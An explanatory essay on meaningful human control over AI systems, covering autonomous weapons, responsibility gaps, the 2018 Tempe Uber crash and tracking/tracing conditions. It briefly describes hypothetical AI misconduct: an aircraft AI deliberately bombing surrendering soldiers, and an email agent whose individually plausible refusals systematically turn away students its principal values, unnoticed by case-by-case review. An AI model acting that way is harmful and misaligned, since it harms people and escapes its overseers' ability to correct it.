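# Meaningful human control over AI systems: named people who are responsible and able to intervene

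## What the requirement asks for and where it came from

People have meaningful human control over an AI system when they control it well enough for others to hold them fairly responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Governments and researchers now also apply it to cars, hospitals and public offices. It usually comes with a demand for a responsible person, an identifiable individual who must answer for the system's use whether or not they watch it run.

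Meeting the requirement takes more than putting a person next to the machine. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb goes on. A human has fired the weapon, they write, but human control over it is "far from meaningful". The same problem could arise in a benefits office. Software recommends ending a family's payments, a light comes on at an official's desk, and the payments stop only when the official presses a button to approve. But the official does not know whose payments will stop or why, and so has no reason to approve one recommendation and reject another.

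Horowitz and Scharre see the problem as the missing information, not how much of the work the machine does. They compare the button-presser with a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. Sensors and computers supply everything the pilot knows about the target, a computer guides the missile, and the pilot may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot in control, because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether this particular attack is lawful and appropriate.

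People can also lack control for reasons other than missing information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. For example, an official may be able to change the date of the last payment but not the finding of fraud behind it. A person may also act deliberately and still lack control, because they cannot respond properly under the circumstances or because they misjudge what the system can do.

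### How the phrase began and spread

Talk of "human control" over weapons is older than the phrase "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces it to a 2010 statement by a group of experts in Berlin and a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, added the word "meaningful" in an April 2013 paper on British government policy.

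In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described it as "only a small technical step" from an aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and stated that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the laws of war. Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and that this alone is not sufficient control. A promise of human control therefore rules out very little unless it defines what counts as control.

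Article 36 proposed three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested an object as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. All three apply to each attack, because Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need separate and timely consideration.

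An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, by one of the concept's original authors, credits the phrase to Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36. It also warns that control in this sense means a set of processes and rules, not a physical grip on the weapon. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used similar wording around the same time. He told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK reported in *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*.

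Many states preferred a control requirement to a ban. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give three reasons. The requirement leaves room for some autonomous functions, people without technical training can understand it, and it lets negotiators avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. But it was also vague. As early as 2014, UNIDIR noticed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether people should control the weapon, some of its functions or each use of it. States have argued over the definition at UN talks ever since.

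Within a few years, the idea spread to civilian uses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to self-driving cars in 2018 and set two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts (tracking), and its outcomes must lead back to a person who understands it (tracing). The 2024 research handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce covers automated vehicles, decision-support software, and robots in surgery and care. In its *AI Playbook*, the UK Government (2025) made "meaningful human control at the right stages" one of ten principles for departments that use AI. Officials must validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Chatbots reply too fast for anyone to review each answer, so departments must instead test them before release, check them regularly once they are live, and give users a way to report problems and prompt a human review.

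*Humanwashing* (2026) gives a reason why the idea carries over so readily. It finds that the three problems the philosopher Linda Eggert raised about lethal systems (compliance, dignity and responsibility) also arise in healthcare, finance, vehicles and aviation. It also notes that where a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, developers have an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" and do nothing more.

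None of this establishes how much control people should keep. Abbink and colleagues caution against overrating human control, because a machine may be faster and more accurate than a person, and a self-driving car cannot drive drunk.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by the human's place in the loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch added that supervision of some on-the-loop weapons is so limited that they are in effect out-of-the-loop weapons. It cited the writer Peter W. Singer, who reported that the operator of the C-RAM, an American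 gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, had about half a second to overrule it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal test based on what happens if the human does nothing. If no decision comes out, the human is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision goes ahead but the human could have changed or prevented it, the human is on the loop and works as a switch. These are neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between the two.

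One person can hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver must confirm every lane change (in the loop) and can override the car's choice of route (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

A person's place in the loop does not, on its own, show how much control that person has. The official with the light and the button is in the loop by the strictest version of this test but has no meaningful control. Conversely, someone outside the loop can have meaningful control. Article 36, in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), discusses shells that search an area for a heat signature like that of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match. The commander cannot choose the target after launch, and a tractor or a school bus might also match.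 But Article 36 thought that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander should be able to know what else is there and apply the law.

Human oversight, a separate idea, is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system and intervening to prevent or reduce harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that an organisation has to designate people for this task and train them. They judge oversight's effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Baum and Laux likewise require an overseer to be prepared for the task and in a position to carry it out, so clicking "approve" on everything without real judgement does not make someone an overseer.

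Oversight is therefore judged by how much harm it prevents, and meaningful human control by whether it would be fair to hold someone responsible. A hospital safety officer who reviews error rates every week and has a faulty model retrained may prevent a good deal of harm without having any say in the diagnosis of any one patient. Gaube and colleagues describe a worse mismatch, in which badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it. They call the result an illusion of human control.

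### Responsibility, liability and accountability

In everyday speech, "responsible" has at least three meanings. Moral responsibility means that someone can fairly be praised or blamed for an outcome. Legal liability means that the law can penalize someone or require them to pay. Accountability is a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences.

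A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how liability, accountability and moral responsibility can differ. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian on a public road after the automated system failed to brake in time and the operator on board did not intervene. According to Abbink and colleagues, the court case left only the operator liable. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes for the federal government, also examined the company's conduct and named its weak safety culture as a key cause. The Board cannot punish anyone, so it held the company accountable only in a limited sense, by asking questions and making a public judgement. Abbink and colleagues add that Arizona's regulator arguably bears some responsibility as well, a moral claim that can be true even though no court acted on it.

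The law requires different degrees of control in different cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability, under which a person must pay for a harm even without being at fault, requires only a fairly simple causal link to the event, while criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature can therefore make someone pay for the damage an AI system does without proof that this person deserves blame. But according to Abbink and colleagues, it cannot declare a person to be in control merely to have someone to hold accountable, and whether the person was in control has to be established independently.

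### Four demands

Meaningful human control combines four separate demands. Someone must be identifiable as the person responsible for the system's use. That person must be answerable to a body that can require an explanation and act on it. They must know enough to see when to intervene and what effect intervening would have, which philosophers call epistemic access. They must also have causal power, the ability in practice to change or stop what the system does.

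Article 36's three requirements already contained much of this. But its "action" was only the human act that starts an attack, while causal power also includes changing or halting something already under way. Writers disagree about how far that power must extend. Horowitz and Scharre reject the proposal that a commander must always be able to call off an attack, arguing that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock. They ask instead for weapons designed and tested for control, and for operators trained to use them.

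The official with the button is identifiable, may well be answerable, and can block any decision by not pressing. Only knowledge is missing.

Any of the four can fail while the other three hold. Identification fails when ten caseworkers share one login and nobody can find out which of them approved a wrongful recommendation, even though all ten are well informed, answer to the same disciplinary board and are free to reject recommendations. Answerability fails when a named engineer at a foreign supplier understands the system and can switch it off, but no court, regulator or customer can make her explain why she left it running. Knowledge fails when a named doctor answers to a hospital board and may overrule the software's urgency score, but sees only the score and not the blood test that contradicts it. Power fails when a named official who must defend the decision before a tribunal can see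 that the software has confused two people with the same name, but cannot stop the letter from going out.

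## Why a person must be answerable: harms with no one to blame, and blame on the wrong person

An organisation can name a person as responsible for any system it runs, but it may not be fair to blame that person when the system causes harm. Sometimes it would be unfair to blame anyone, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. At other times, people blame someone who had little control over what happened. The demand for a responsible person is largely an attempt to prevent responsibility gaps, but organisations that meet it carelessly can end up with scapegoats.

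### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines an office tower lift whose software learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The delay makes the executive miss a meeting and costs a lot of money. Who is to blame for the loss?

Matthias starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had suitable alternatives to choose from. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because candles do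 not normally explode.

This arrangement does not work for the learning lift. Its software has changed its own settings since installation to suit the building, so neither the manufacturer nor the people who run the building could have predicted or prevented the executive's wait. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be at fault for failing to warn buyers about the risks of such lifts. But if the warning was adequate, nobody had enough control over this failure to deserve blame for it. Society must then either give up learning machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

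Some techniques take away more control than others. A programmer can read and correct the rules in an old-fashioned expert system. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, and Matthias argues that its designers can find out what it has learned only by testing it. A reinforcement learning system improves by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable if it learns while in use. The argument is strongest for systems that learn this way, because a company that freezes a system's settings before release can at least test the exact version its customers will use.

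Matthias considers software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. No human expert is there to check each result and take responsibility for it, and if one were available to verify every diagnosis, nobody would need the software.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates who might be put on trial.

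The programmers are not to blame if they warned the military that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets. They are also not to blame for choices the aircraft makes after learning from experience, just as parents are not to blame for what their children do after leaving home.

The armed forces prefer to hold the commander who sent the aircraft responsible. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow agrees that existing weapons are similar enough to artillery for the same rule to apply. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more a weapon really does choose, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices.

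The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow argues that it makes sense to blame something only if it makes sense to punish it, and that punishment must involve suffering. The army could dismantle the aircraft, but a grieving relative would hardly accept this as punishment unless the aircraft could suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy.

Sparrow draws a stronger conclusion than Matthias, that it is wrong to use a weapon if no one can answer for the deaths it causes. He adds the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe this even to enemies, as a minimal form of respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why.

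Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but expects the speed of combat to force people out of the decision. A version of the problem exists even while people still approve attacks. A fighter pilot may rely on a computer to tell friend from foe, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer is wrong. Horowitz and Scharre consider a pilot in much the same position to be in control, so the two sides disagree about how much people can rely on a computer and still count as making the decision themselves.

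### Is it enough to know the risk?

Critics have mostly attacked the premise about control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, argues that people can be responsible for harm without having control at the moment it occurs. In its example, a driver who knows they have epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The chapter holds the driver responsible because they knew the risk and chose to drive. It applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the occupant of a self-driving car. Neither can predict a particular accident, but both know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen. The chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

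Both sides of the debate over responsibility gaps use the example of child soldiers. Sparrow uses it to show how a gap arises, because children are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too young to be fully responsible for what they do. The Cambridge chapter uses it to argue that there need not be a gap, since most of us would blame the officer who gave the child a gun.

We can fairly blame people for taking unreasonable risks. It is wrong to send a child into battle even if the child never fires a shot, and it can be reckless to drive when you know you may have a seizure. But these examples are easier than the cases that matter, in which people have taken reasonable care. Suppose a hospital buys diagnostic software after careful trials, tells its doctors how often the software is wrong, and gives them time to check its results. If the software and the doctors then miss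 a tumour, it is hard to say who did anything wrong, even though everyone knew this would happen to some patient sooner or later.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that such cases will occur but deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we still build them. On their view, society must reduce the total risk from a technology and minimise the risk to each person involved. If it does both, and keeps failures as rare as is technologically feasible, some people will still die with nobody to blame, but no one will have wronged them.

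Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps of this kind are acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to establish. We know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for a system whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, programmers and users. If engineers decide what is feasible, they may sincerely conclude that nobody is to blame when the rest of us would disagree. There is a parallel in medicine, where courts in some English-speaking countries have moved away from relying only on doctors to say whether another doctor was negligent.

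### Is there a gap at all?

Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the central argument as a choice between two possibilities. Either we can trace the harm to a responsible human, and there is no gap, or we cannot, and there is nobody it would be fitting to blame. In the second case it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame, so there is no gap when nobody does.

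Sparrow objects that an army had a choice of weapons and picked one that would leave nobody answerable for the dead. The army cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody is answerable, because that is what Sparrow objects to. Lightning is different because nobody chose to use it. If lightning kills a farmer, relatives who insist on finding a culprit are confused, and we do not call the lack of a culprit a responsibility gap.

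Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that we might attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines. According to Danaher, the philosopher Christian List has developed a related idea by comparing AI systems with groups such as companies, which we already hold responsible although they are not people. The comparison is less helpful than it seems. When a court fines a company, the owners lose money and the managers may lose their jobs, but it is unclear who or what would feel the penalty if a court fined software.

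### Four gaps and some substitutes for blame

Much of this dispute assumes that responsibility is one thing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the gap into four:

- A culpability gap arises when nobody deserves blame for a harm, as when a road crash was avoidable but no individual could have predicted or prevented it.
- A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
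- A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not say how it works.
- An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it.

Matthias and Sparrow write about culpability. Settling who is culpable can leave the other three responsibility gaps open. A doctor might be plainly at fault for a wrong diagnosis and still be unable to explain it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that all four gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies produced harms with no obvious culprit long before AI, because so many people contributed to them.

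Strict liability can compensate the injured cyclist or the patient with the missed tumour even if nobody deserves blame. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a company rich enough to treat compensation as a running cost may have little reason to become more careful. Liability rules also do nothing about reckless conduct that happens to hurt no one. Criminal punishment cannot fill this gap because it requires much more control than liability does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that convicting people who lacked that control would be both difficult and unfair.

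Another substitute is to hold a group responsible. This suits a company failure that resulted from many small lapses, none serious enough to justify punishing the person who committed it. It is a poor substitute if the company then treats the problem as no particular person's responsibility. A hospital that accepts collective responsibility for a faulty system can still need a named person with the authority to switch it off.

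Danaher, by contrast, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator when there were too few. Danaher calls such a choice tragic because someone with a strong claim loses out whatever the doctor does, and the doctor may carry the distress for years. We can pretend the choice was not tragic, accept responsibility for it, or delegate it. Another person would suffer in our place, but a machine would not, so delegating to a machine spares everyone this distress, provided we resist the urge to find a human to blame afterwards.

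Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, and to systems that are reliable and really weigh the competing claims. Too much delegation might also leave us worse at making moral decisions ourselves. Even so, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci would object that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves.

Di Nucci seems right about at least part of this. Somebody has to judge that the machine is reliable, and that judgement can be careful or careless, but it is not tragic. Danaher's argument also doesn't help with most of the errors that worry people about AI. When software confuses two benefit claimants who have the same name, the software is wrong, and there is no painful conflict of values.

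The Cambridge chapter offers another reason not to fear responsibility gaps. Blame helps to prevent further harm and affirms the victim's worth, but we can do both in other ways. A programmer can correct a faulty system without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier. Both are possible, but the programmer has to want to correct the system, and the family does not learn from a funeral why the soldier died. Somebody has to give them the answer that Sparrow thought they were owed.

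### Blaming the nearest person

Fear that no one will be blamed can push people to blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash and absorbs the force to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame when a complicated system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it. This may happen by accident or by design.

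Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then stuck open and water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they concluded that there was too much water in the system. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

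Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that human error was mainly to blame. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but they made them because their instruments misled them. Other people had designed those instruments, and the plant's managers had known about the troublesome pipe for weeks and decided not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

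This should make us cautious about arguing that people are responsible for a harm because they knew the risk. The Cambridge chapter describes the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious culprit when the car hits a cyclist, because the occupant knew that such accidents happen. But the manufacturer knew this too, and knew far more about how likely they were and what might prevent them. If everyone who knowingly accepts a risk is responsible for it, the occupant is only one of many responsible parties, though in practice blame tends to stop with the first one identified.

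### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and the car's systems and take over in an emergency.

Vasquez could brake or steer at any time, but the car gave her very little warning that she needed to. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and so failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but then delayed braking for a full second, as Uber had programmed it to do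 to avoid reacting to false alarms. It warned Vasquez only about 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking system installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, to keep it from interfering with Uber's own software.

The Board found that Vasquez's phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that she looked up only about a second before the crash. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard, and it named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause.

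In criticizing Uber's safety culture, the Board said the company had assessed the risks of its testing poorly and supervised its drivers ineffectively. In 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its managers could have reviewed video of the drivers at work but rarely did. Uber had also done too little about complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when someone watches a machine that nearly always works.

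Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. A year after the crash, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person to face criminal charges, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

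Vasquez is only partly a case of a moral crumple zone, because she had a working brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, and it was fair to ask why she did not. But Uber's managers had more control than she did over nearly everything else that contributed to Herzberg's death, including whether a second person would be in the car to notice if the first stopped paying attention. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the legal process for its narrow notion of control, which focused only on the person who could have stopped the car that night. The crash left no culpability gap in the strict sense, because there was someone to convict, but the conviction covered only a small part of what had gone wrong.

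### How people assign blame

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) used a simulated delivery drone to test whether people feel less responsible when a machine leaves them nothing to decide. They recruited 280 people online and kept 274 in the final sample. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flight. In each video the drone got into trouble, a sound alerted the participant, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

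A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six actions, four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one crash. They then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

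Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about why it had happened. People with two options did not feel significantly more or less responsible than people with six. The participants with one option could still have rejected it, but people in all the groups rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, perhaps because doing nothing could not save the drone.

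The people with one option also crashed least in the first nine flights, which is unsurprising because the AI had already picked the right answer for them. Faas and colleagues see a dilemma here, since the design that made the drone safest also made its overseers feel least responsible. Performance was not significantly better with two options than with six. If a person has no real choice and their presence improves nothing, it is hard to see why the law should require it.

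The results show how responsible participants felt, and those feelings can be wrong. No option would have prevented the last crash, so people with six choices had no more power over it than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. An organisation could exploit this by offering its staff options that make no difference. Participants with several options had also made more mistakes in the earlier flights, and some may have had those crashes in mind when they answered, which could explain part of the result. The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone was at risk.

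Participants also rated how responsible the AI and its developer were. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between groups. Faas and colleagues report the same for the AI in their abstract, but their detailed results show a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Overall, participants held the AI about as responsible as its developer. Faas and colleagues find this worrying because an overseer who treats the AI as a moral agent may assume it has already considered whether its recommendation is right.

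People who judge an accident from outside have a different bias. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to read about fatal crashes involving cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, readers mostly blamed the one at fault. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. This is roughly what happened to Vasquez, whose own failure drew attention away from the failures of the car and the company that built its software.

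Together these experiments suggest that neither the overseer's conscience nor public opinion is a reliable guide to who had control, so someone has to find out, preferably before anything goes wrong. An employer should ask what problems a caseworker could notice, and what they could do about them, before making that caseworker responsible for a benefits system. If the caseworker could notice or do very little, naming them only decides in advance whom to blame, unless the employer gives them the information, time and authority they lack. The employer can instead name someone who already has these, such as the manager who chose the system and can withdraw it.

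## What makes control meaningful: responsiveness to reasons and a traceable person

A manager who can withdraw a benefits system and a cleaner who can unplug its server both have some control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to work out when control is good enough for blame to be fair. They extended a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions to cover what people do through machines. This gave them two conditions, tracking and tracing, which philosophers and engineers have been trying to apply and improve since 2018.

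### Guidance control

They began with guidance control, which the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza set out in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a 1998 book. You have guidance control of an action when the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is your own.

A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of situations, it would lead a person to recognise a strong reason and act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know that they ought to go out, but be unable to do it. We don't blame them, because even a strong reason makes no difference to what they do. We consider other situations only to learn what the process is like, so the person need not have been able to bring them about, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

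The process behind a decision is your own if you have taken responsibility for it. This means you believe, on good evidence, that your decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame you for the effects. If you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you are still responsible for the result. When a brainwashed person's behaviour responds to reasons, the reasons are somebody else's.

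Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose this theory partly because it allows people to be responsible for decisions that involve machines. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes, provided the causes work in the right way. Some of those causes can lie outside a person's head. Other philosophers think that responsibility requires a special power to escape ordinary causes, and on that view it might disappear whenever a person hands a decision to a machine. When a general sends out an autonomous weapon, the process that leads to an attack includes the general's judgement, the staff's planning, and the weapon's sensors and software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether that whole process responds to reasons and whether it belongs to anyone.

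### Tracking

They use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to define what it means for a machine to respond to reasons. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win against Nadal. While you are making coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, and turn off the television, convinced that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief was true and justified, but you did not know that he was the champion.

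Nozick explains why with four conditions. A person knows a proposition only if:

1. The proposition is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If it were true, the person would believe it.

Your belief about Federer fails the third condition, because the recording would have convinced you even if he had lost. A belief that meets the last two conditions tracks the truth, much as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature.

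The same conditions apply to a system that reports whether children are present at a target. It must report children if, and only if, they are there, including in situations that have not come up yet, so a record of correct reports is not enough.

A classifier that sorts photographs of wolves and huskies shows the difference. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it learned to detect snow. It labelled new photographs without a mistake because snow and wolves went together in those too. But it would label a husky in snow as a wolf, which breaks the third condition, and presumably label a wolf on grass as a husky, which breaks the fourth. Software for detecting benefit fraud could do well on past cases in the same way, by picking out a postcode where inspectors once made most of their visits.

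Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both the facts and human reasons, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls world-tracking and reason-tracking. Under their tracking condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software stand between a person and the effects. Suppose a benefits office decides that no family with a seriously ill child should lose payments over a late form. If the software keeps recommending that the office cut off such families, it fails to track the office's reasons, even if it is always right about whose form was late.

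No system responds to every reason, so somebody has to decide how much responsiveness its purpose requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a robot in a hospital to respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. But a robot could respond to nearly all such signs and still miss the one that matters in a particular case. The same problem arises when guidance control is applied to people, since it seems unfair to blame someone for ignoring a reason they could not have recognised.

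### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons at the moment of the crash. We still hold the driver responsible because, while sober, they chose to drink knowing they would be driving. Philosophers say that responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

The same issue arises with aircraft, where more people are involved. A collision avoidance system can steer an aircraft away from another one in a fraction of a second. Pilots normally defer to it, but they may override it, for example when the other pilot is plainly ignoring their own system. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots must check before they fly that the equipment will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and then cannot avoid a collision is responsible because of the earlier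 failure.

The pilot can't check everything, though, and has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot made every reasonable check and one of these people did not do their job, responsibility traces back to that person. It can also trace back to the designers, who have a duty to build the system so that pilots can check it.

The tracing condition therefore requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may fairly blame them for those effects because of their role.

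The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know an autonomous weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Together they have all the necessary understanding, but no one person does, which leaves a responsibility gap. Better training might close the gap, but an order making the commanders responsible would not.

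### No operator, and no promise of good results

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system while it runs. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians might still be under meaningful human control if engineers give it a separate lane where it will never meet any. The car then no longer has to respond to reasons it would miss. The people who designed the car and the road are in control, even if nobody is in the car.

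Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee that a system does good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants, and she understands what it will do and that others will blame her for it. They conclude that the weapon is under her control and she is guilty of a deliberate and unlawful attack.

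### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the "relevant" reasons in the tracking condition to belong to human beings, but they do not specify which ones. The reasons may be those of operators, designers, programmers or legislators. A car that stays within the speed limit when its impatient driver wants to exceed it can still be under meaningful human control, because it responds to the legislators' reasons.

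In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) tried to define the condition more precisely for cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. They ranked reasons by their closeness to the action. The intention to brake now is a near, or proximal, reason. The plan to get home safely is more distant, or distal, and so are a society's values and norms. A car may brake, merge and give way at the right moments and still fail to respond to the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

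In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, that manages the correspondence of the head of a research group. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, and by the end of the week the agent has turned down a disproportionate share of their requests. The head of the group cares a great deal about mentoring, but this makes no difference to what the agent does. Someone who checked the refusals one at a time might find nothing wrong.

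The ordering helps identify reasons that a designer might overlook, but it does not show which should take priority when they conflict. That is a moral and political question. Two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular car meets it, because they disagree about what the car should do.

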